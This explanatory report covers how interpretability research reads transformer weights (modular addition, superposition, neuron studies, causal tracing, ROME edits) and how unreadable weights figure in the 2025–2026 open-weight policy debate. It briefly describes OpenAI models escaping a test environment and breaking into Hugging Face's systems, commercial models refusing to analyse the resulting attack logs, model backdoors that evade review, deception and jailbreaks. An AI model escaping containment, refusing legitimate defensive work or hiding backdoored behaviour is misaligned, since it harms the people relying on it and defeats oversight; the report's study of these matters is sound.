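# Can interpretability research make the knowledge in neural network weights readable, and what would that change about controlling access to them?

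## What does it mean that a model's weights cannot be read?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and together with the architecture (the fixed plan of what the network multiplies by what, and in which order), they determine everything the network does. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026). Moonshot released all of them on 27 July 2026, and developers may now download, run and further train the model, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Anyone with enough disk space can open the files and look at every number, but nobody can tell from looking what the model has stored about, say, virology.

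A model's weights stay fixed once training is over. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes anew for each input. The difference matters here because much of the research on the insides of models examines activations, while people download, steal or restrict access to the weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps using the idea of a residual stream. Each token position has a running vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its result back in. Layers pass information to one another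 through the stream, which does no processing itself.

Attention layers move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A report about the Impressionists has". To predict "has" rather than "have", the model needs information from "report", several tokens earlier, which an attention head can supply. The head scores the current position and each earlier one, and converts the scores into proportions. It then multiplies the vectors from those positions by a trained matrix and adds up the results in those proportions.

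MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. Leaving out some details, the formula is

MLP(x) = g(x·W_in)·W_out

where x is the vector from the stream, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, and g is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that comes out of g is the activation of one neuron. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector, with its pattern in W_in, plus a vector in W_out that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a high score means a likely next token.

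The weights are the entries of all these matrices. They start out random. The training program runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that networks "aren't built; they're grown". No one chooses the value of each weight or decides which weights will handle, for example, French verbs.

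### One line of code and 226,000 weights

Suppose a program must add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, as a clock does with 12. A programmer writes `(a + b) % 113`. Anyone who knows the notation can see what the line does for every possible input and what to change if the divisor should be 97.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do the same sum. It has a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 neurons, for a total of roughly 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes it got nearly all of the remaining pairs right. The network does what the line of code does, but its weights would fill several hundred printed pages with decimals.

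The researchers then worked out what the decimals do. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Each number is a turn of the dial, and adding means turning again: 100 marks and then 20 more carries the pointer past zero and leaves it at 7, the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains the trick by noting that a turn of 370 degrees ends exactly where a turn of 10 degrees does. The network runs five such dials at different speeds, with frequencies w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention and MLP layers combine them with the school identity

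cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for sines. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices then compute cos(w(a+b−c)) and add up the five results. Every one of the cosines peaks at the correct c, and for wrong candidates they largely cancel. To check the account, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see whether the output changes. Without the five frequencies the network did no better than chance. Without all the other frequencies it did slightly better than before.

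So with enough work, people can sometimes read trained weights completely. But this network was tiny and had one job, which the researchers knew in advance. Even knowing the job doesn't tell you how a network does it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, although the paper itself argues that they share one abstract algorithm.

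### Why seeing every number is not enough

Interpretability researchers don't have the difficulty getting data that most sciences have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers have the exact weights, can compute the output for any input, can intervene at any point in the network, and can repeat an experiment perfectly. They compare this to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will. That physicist would still have to work out how the weather behaves, just as researchers with the exact weights still have to work out how the network produces its outputs.

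In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a neural network to compiled software. The weights correspond to the program binary, the compiled form that a processor runs and that people do not normally read. The architecture corresponds to the processor, and the activations to the contents of memory. A statement such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y are. A weight is like the 5 because it determines how one activation affects a later one and has no meaning apart from those two. People do reverse engineer binaries, and Olah expects reverse engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

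The numbers in a model's weights are also partly arbitrary, a difficulty that compiled programs mostly lack. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match would give a model with identical behaviour but different numbers throughout those matrices. There is therefore no special reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything. Neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because g acts on each of them separately and so singles out those axes.

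### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

Researchers call the units of meaning "features". A feature is a property of the input, such as "plural", "written in French" or "mentions a particular footballer", that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The term has no agreed formal definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. When features overlap, a reader can't simply go through the dimensions one at a time, as they could if every feature had its own neuron or dimension.

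The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. If the features matter equally, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart. A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products. When only A is active, reading A returns 1. Reading B returns −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, even though B is inactive. This error is called interference. ReLU sets it to zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly.

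| Active features | Stored vector | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features active, each is recovered at half strength, and with all three active they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active together. Many features of language are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models can identify people with only modest public profiles, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

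The same arrangement makes the network hard to read. The first coordinate of the stored vector equals A − 0.5B − 0.5C, so a change in any of the three features changes it. A neuron that responds to unrelated things in this way is called polysemantic. Even after a researcher identifies A and subtracts its direction, B and C are easy to mistake for one feature. Only the vertical axis remains, with B at 0.87 and C at −0.87, so they look like its positive and negative ends. This report later covers sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating such mixtures, along with other methods for watching a model run.

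Researchers now dispute how well this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably carry over to large networks, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Other groups have reported findings consistent with this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis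 for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls with size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. This result concerns how many neurons one would have to read, and leaves open whether single neurons make sense. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what one counts as one job. On present evidence, neurons look much more legible than most of the field believed in 2023, but the content of a large model is still spread over a great many of them.

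### Four degrees of readability

People often mean different things when they say that weights are or are not readable, and it helps to distinguish four of them. Locating means finding which weights, neurons or directions carry a given piece of content, usually tested by ablation. Describing means saying in words what such a part does. Predicting means using that description to work out how the part will behave on new inputs, without running the network. Listing means making a complete inventory of what the weights store.

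Descriptions of neurons can be tested by how well they predict the neurons' activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a description, distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. These are good results, but random text is an easy contrast, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. The paper also documents a neuron that fires mainly on Colorado and, rarely, on tornadoes. A description that left out the tornadoes would still predict this neuron's activity very well on average.

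That omission would count as a failure in listing, which is the main reason listing is the hardest of the four. The other three concern something a researcher has already found, but a list must also cover what nobody has found, and good average accuracy does not help with that. Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of neuron poles are not yet understood. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

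Features have no settled definition, so it is also unclear what a complete list of them would contain. Olah notes that defining features as properties people can articulate would exclude any that humans do not understand. A list must also hold for inputs that nobody has tried. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that arise between features because their storage overlaps, and regard these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one example to explaining the whole model.

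Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list of features because it could support claims that a model never does certain things, and could help researchers catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. Such a claim would usually be that certain features play no part in certain computations, not that they are missing from the list, since a model that represents the world will represent unsavoury things too. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued this kind of full understanding. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons given include urgent present needs, so the shift is weak evidence about whether a full list is possible.

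### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Open source is an older term from software. It means that people have the source code, the form in which programmers wrote the program, under a licence that lets them use, study, change and share it. The two often get mixed up: the Chinese headline on Kimi K3's release translates as "Kimi K3 officially open-sourced". If Olah's comparison is right, weights are closer to the binary. The nearest thing a model has to source code is the training program and the training data, which people did write and collect. (Whether the open-source comparison belongs in policy is a separate argument.)

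Along with the weights, Moonshot published a technical report on the architecture and training methods, three pieces of infrastructure software, and a licence that governs use, according to 凤凰网科技, which lists no training data. Outsiders can host and modify a model released this way, as Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* shortly before the release. They can also record every activation, ablate any part, and test any input without asking the developer.

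*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity, and people who download a model's weights still face both. Proprietary opacity comes from withholding a model's internals, data and prompts. Publishing the weights reveals the internals, but not the data or the instructions a company adds when it runs the model as a service. Complexity opacity comes from the computation itself, which is too high-dimensional and unintuitive for most people to follow, often including experts. Publishing the weights lets many more people work on this problem but does not solve it. Moonshot's own engineers can answer questions about the model's origins that a downloader cannot, because they can consult the training data and the records of the training run. But when they have only the 2.8 trillion numbers to work from, they face the same difficulty as a downloader in interpreting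 them.

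## Why does unreadability figure in calls to restrict weights?

Nobody can list what the weights of a model like Kimi K3 store, and some people see this as a reason not to release the weights of powerful models publicly. The full argument has four premises, though speeches and policy papers rarely state them all together.

1. A powerful model may have seriously harmful capabilities, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.
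2. Nobody can establish by inspecting the weights that it has no such capabilities.
3. People who hold the weights can remove the safeguards that the developer added.
4. Nobody can undo a release, because the developer has no control over the copies.

The conclusion is that developers should keep such weights private, or at least withhold them until someone has shown that publishing them is safe.

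Only the second premise is about unreadability. The other three could be true of a fully readable model. For example, anyone can read a printed recipe for a poison, but its publisher cannot get it back from the people who bought it. Unreadability alone is also no reason to restrict anything. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do clock arithmetic was harmless even before they could read it.

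### What unreadability adds to the argument

Unreadability matters mainly because it stops anyone from settling the "may" in the first premise. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* explains the concern that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction, particularly biological ones. Anthropic had not established whether the model could do this, even though its staff had both the weights and the training data. Because the weights stayed on servers it controlled, Anthropic could add extra safeguards and monitor how people used the model. A company that publishes its weights gives up both options, so the same doubt should worry it more.

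An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose that releasing a model brings benefits worth 4 and keeping its weights private is worth 0. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance the model has a harmful capability, which would do damage worth 100 if the model were released.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection and no recall | 4 − 0.05 × 100 | −1 |
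| The developer can recall the model after damage worth 10 | 4 − 0.05 × 10 | 3.5 |
| Perfect inspection before release, but no recall | 0.95 × 4 | 3.8 |

If the developer can neither inspect the weights nor recall them, it should keep them. If it could do either, it should release them. But if the chance of a harmful capability were 1 per cent, release would be worth 3 even without inspection or recall. Unreadability explains why the chance is hard to bring down to zero, but it is not evidence that the chance is high. Anyone arguing for restriction needs other evidence for that, such as tests of what similar models can do.

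Unreadability also makes safeguards more important. If developers could find and remove everything a model stores about pathogens, they would have less need of safeguards that only stop the model from passing it on. Some researchers are trying to train models that keep such knowledge in a removable module, which would serve the same purpose. Unreadability also makes the irreversibility of release a bigger problem, because people keep discovering what a model can do after it is released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that society may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have misused it. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. That rule puts the burden of proof on developers, and it is harder to meet when they cannot read the weights.

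A developer can test a model without reading its weights. Tests are much better at showing that a capability is present than that it is absent, since a better prompt or further training may bring out what the testers missed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all the evaluation practices the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none. A good deal of the present doubt about these models therefore comes from a lack of suitable tests rather than from the limits of testing.

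### Amodei on opacity and the "security buffer"

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei traced many of the risks of AI to opacity. He was writing mostly about models that companies keep on their own servers. His first worry was that models might develop aims their makers never intended, including a tendency to deceive. Developers can look for this by questioning a model, but he compared that to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but can't be relied on.

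Amodei's account of misuse comes closest to the second premise. He writes that people worry models will help make biological or cyber weapons because developers cannot reliably stop a model from knowing dangerous things or divulging them. Users can trick a model past its filters in a huge number of ways, and developers learn that a trick exists only by finding it. If researchers could look inside the model, they might systematically block all such tricks and characterise "what dangerous knowledge the models have". Characterising that knowledge amounts to listing, the hardest of the four degrees of readability, though only for one area of knowledge. Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, the company had found about 3 per cent at best.

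Amodei also saw that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence *for* the risks. Researchers had not caught a model plotting, which left only theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both reactions. This seems right, and it means that neither a developer claiming safety nor a critic claiming danger can cite unreadable weights as evidence.

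Amodei does not call for restricting weights in the essay, though he says in a footnote that open weights present additional dangers because of what happens to safeguards. He does recommend that the United States limit exports of advanced chips to China, partly to create a "security buffer" for interpretability. He argues that if democracies have a clear lead as AI becomes very powerful, they can use some of it to understand their models before going further, but if China is level with them, neither side will dare to slow down. Chip controls could provide a lead of one or two years.

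By Amodei's own estimates, the buffer works only if interpretability comes sooner than he expected or powerful AI comes later. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a two-year delay would move the later date to 2029. But he would bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's internal goal was to have tools that reliably detect most model problems sooner, by 2027. In another footnote, Amodei also doubted that even companies within democratic countries would slow down.

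The lead has since turned out smaller than the plan requires. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a commentary of August 2026, puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier. Amodei himself wrote for Anthropic in July 2026 that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring China to within a few months of that frontier.

Even if the buffer had worked as planned, unreadability would have been only an additional reason for him to support chip controls. His older reason is that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and he would still have that reason if the weights were fully readable.

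Three months after the essay, Amodei used unreadability to make a different point. Asked whether free open models might take away Anthropic's customers, he replied that people can see the source code in software, whereas with AI "we can't see inside the model". The usual benefits of open source, where many people's contributions add up, do not carry over to AI in quite the same way, he said, according to the transcript of Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). He called open source a red herring and said he only asks whether a competing model is good. Amodei, who sells closed models, was talking about business and drew no conclusion about who should be allowed to have weights. But he was also making a checkable claim about software, and much of the industry disagrees with it.

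### The open letter of July 2026

The disagreement is clearest in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026. Well over a hundred companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face (which runs the main site for sharing models) and Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, but Anthropic did not.

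The signers begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. They think open weights can do for AI what open source did for software by letting small firms and universities build on advanced models, keeping prices down through competition, and freeing customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they deny that weights must therefore be restricted.

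They argue that defenders need access to models comparable in strength to the advanced AI that attackers already use. They also argue that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, since it can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Open weights, in their view, let a broad community examine the models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

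An incident earlier that month supports the signers' claim about defence. OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face's staff used open models that they could run themselves, according to Axios. The incident has little bearing on reading weights, because Hugging Face didn't need to know how the models did the work.

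Axios also observed that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to models that only it has. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit the pattern as well.

The signers and Amodei both complain that people can't see inside models, but they mean different things and could both be right. The signers object to what Abiri calls proprietary opacity, which publishing the weights reduces. Amodei's essay is about complexity opacity, which remains after publication.

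### How well does the comparison with software hold?

Open-source software becomes more secure when people read the code, find faulty lines and correct them. Other programmers read each correction to check that it does only what it should, and the project then adds it to the next version. Corrections by different people to different parts of the program can usually go into the same version.

The first step changes with open weights, because outsiders cannot look for a faulty line of code and look for faulty behaviour instead. The signers themselves say that the community will examine "behavior". People can also study behaviour in closed models by sending them questions, though having the weights lets them do it more thoroughly. Correcting a fault is different too, because fine-tuning changes a great many numbers at once, and other people cannot read the change to see what else it did. *Beyond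 the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, in ways that standard tests often did not detect. And two groups that improve separate copies have no dependable way of combining their work, which is roughly what Amodei meant when he said that the benefits of open source are not additive here in the usual way.

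The comparison with source code is weakest for hidden sabotage, which inspection currently detects much less reliably than "anyone can inspect it" suggests. A developer can train a model to behave badly only when a particular phrase or situation appears, which security researchers call a backdoor. A reviewer reading source code might notice a strange condition, but a model's backdoor is spread through its weights. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, calls such backdoors extraordinarily difficult, perhaps impossible, for security teams to find by conventional code review or testing unless they know what to look for. A compromised model could pass the leading safety benchmarks.

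On the other side, interpretability research itself is strong evidence for the letter. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and inneratom-ai all studied open models without having to ask a developer for permission. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* counts such outside safety research among the main benefits of open weights. A commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly touched the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked on ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters. The neuron studies fit that objection, since Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues used Qwen models about one-eightieth the size of Kimi K3. If most of the research benefit comes from models of that size, it is a weak reason for releasing the very largest, although better tools may change this.

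Olah's comparison with a compiled program fits better, except that weights are easier to modify than most compiled programs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already noted in the debate of 2023 and 2024 that outsiders who have only the weights may be less able to assess a model, and that the training data may help to explain its outputs.

### Marginal risk and the policy of 2024

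One reply to the argument for restriction makes no claim about readability. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm people can do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. A model that explains how to grow a bacterium adds little risk if a library book explains it as well. Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the additional risk, assesses how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they applied the framework to studies of misuse, they found that the research then available was insufficient to determine the size of the marginal risk for most threats.

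This is a good answer to anyone who treats unreadability as decisive, because researchers can measure marginal risk without reading the weights. They can give a task to some people who have the model and some who do not, and compare the results. But the comparison covers only the tasks and methods the researchers thought of, so they may have missed something, which is the same doubt as in the second premise. The baseline also moves as models are released. Once one capable model is public, the next adds only a little to it, so each release in a long series could have a small marginal risk while the total grew large.

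Marginal risk guided US policy for a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

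Capabilities and estimates of the danger have both changed a lot since then. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where developers release no such models and guard their closed ones well. Most of the figure comes from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. Multiplying the two gives something over 30,000, so the estimate must also allow for a higher chance or worse pandemics. The essay admits that the estimate is very rough. It still advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against releases at this level, since safety research with open weights might prevent a greater disaster later. It expects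 to oppose open weights once models can speed up AI research substantially. The calculation doesn't depend on whether weights can be read, except that safety researchers might try to read them.

### Testing, rivalry and trust in 2026

Hardly anyone now openly demands a general ban on open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* looked for the people leading the opposition to open weights and found nobody who admitted to it, while most AI safety organisations stayed neutral. It advises waiting, because smaller attacks will probably come before catastrophic ones and governments will then act quickly. It concedes that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast. Another problem with waiting is that a prohibition cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, as an August 2026 article in Just Security points out.

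Amodei answered the open letter within days, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression, and he considers it irrelevant whether those models have open weights. His secondary concern is misuse and misalignment. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk here because developers can hardly apply guardrails or monitor use, and cannot withdraw weights they have released. Unreadability is not among these reasons, although he had strongly emphasized it fifteen months earlier.

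Amodei asks for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two mainly concern rivalry with China. Testing addresses danger from any source, and would make sense even if models were readable, just as engineers test-fly an aircraft despite having complete drawings of it. Amodei rejects the signers' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that it helps attackers more, since they might make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions, but leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer could not publish it, mandatory testing would be a conditional restriction. Open models would have more difficulty meeting it,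 because their developers could not promise to monitor them after release.

The White House's summer 2026 framework relies on companies voluntarily submitting closed models rather than on mandatory testing, and explicitly avoids restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials have discussed other measures against Chinese models, such as trade restrictions on their developers. In November they were considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

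The fullest recent case for limiting the use of open-weight models concerns only Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published it on 20 November, and it is mainly about rivalry with China. The chairmen's foreword compares Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid to have removed. Four of the five findings cover how widely American companies use the models, why they choose them, how Chinese developers extracted capabilities from American models, and how Beijing hopes to profit from dependence. The press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get US companies "addicted".

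The fifth finding, that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", comes closer to unreadability. But the supporting evidence came from evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics, and an assessment that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own. According to the foreword, people can strip that model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

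The committees' recommendations indicate that neither unreadability nor irreversibility is their main objection to Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees would bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The committees would also build up American open-weight models to replace them. Those models are just as unreadable, and their developers cannot recall them either.

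Unreadability has an indirect role in this kind of argument. People who cannot inspect a product have to rely on its maker, as most of us do when we install compiled programs. If buyers can't check a model for backdoors, they can reasonably care whether its developer answers to a hostile government, so rivalry with China becomes a reason to distrust a particular set of weights. This reasoning applies to sabotage, which the maker knows about and the buyer doesn't, but it doesn't help with a dangerous capability that the maker has never noticed. A trustworthy American developer could publish a model with such a capability in good faith.

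## How are facts stored in weights, and can they be found there?

To find a capability that nobody has noticed, a developer would need to know how a model stores what it has learned. Researchers have studied this most closely for single facts, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." They split a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle), and look for the weights that make a model answer "Seattle" when given the subject and relation.

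### MLP layers as memories

Most later work starts from the account that Geva, Schuster and colleagues gave in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In their terms, a neuron's key is its pattern in W_in, and its value is the vector in W_out that it adds to the residual stream. On this view, the MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights, are a large memory from which information is retrieved.

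"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested its claim on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers picked ten neurons per layer at random, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the passages. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

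The values were harder to read. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether its top token was the one that actually followed the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched 3.5 per cent of the time, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance but far below what a dictionary with one entry per neuron would produce. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it, so the prediction came from adding many values together.

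### Tracing a fact through the model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method that runs a model three times to find which layers matter for a particular fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
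2. The model reads the same text, but the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one layer and one token they put back the activations from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carried information that the model needed.

The researchers repeated the third run for every layer and token, and averaged the results over 1,000 facts. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention brought back only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

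Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies the information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to predict the next token. But tracing changes only activations, so it can show which layers are involved in recalling a fact but not how their weights store it.

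### Rewriting one fact

To test the weights, Meng and colleagues tried to change a single fact by editing one matrix, a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The edit is

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the layer's output matrix (W_out, arranged so that it multiplies a column of numbers on its right), and W' is the same matrix after the edit.
- k is the key. Here the word means the activations of all the layer's neurons together when the model reads the last token of the subject, averaged over 50 short random lead-ins.
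- v is the new value, the output the layer should give for k. The researchers search for a vector that makes the model predict the new object, say "Paris", while changing as little as possible what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
- C summarises the keys that the layer already uses, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and it steers the edit away from directions that those keys use heavily.
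- Λ is the difference between the output the researchers want and the one they have, scaled so that the edit closes the gap exactly.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix, which the edit adds to W.

Suppose the layer has only two dimensions and C and W are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1, 0) and the new value is v = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), the denominator is 1, and Λ = (−1, 1). The edited matrix W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

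| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated fact | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related fact | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes each output by (−1, 1) multiplied by the key's overlap with (1, 0). The overlap is 0 for the unrelated fact, so its output stays the same, and 0.8 for the related fact, so its output changes unintentionally. If the related fact's key, (0.8, 0.6), were so common that it dominated C, the formula would protect that fact, but the output for the unrelated key (0, 1) would move to about (1.33, −0.33). In two dimensions, the formula can't protect both. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it probably has even more keys to protect.

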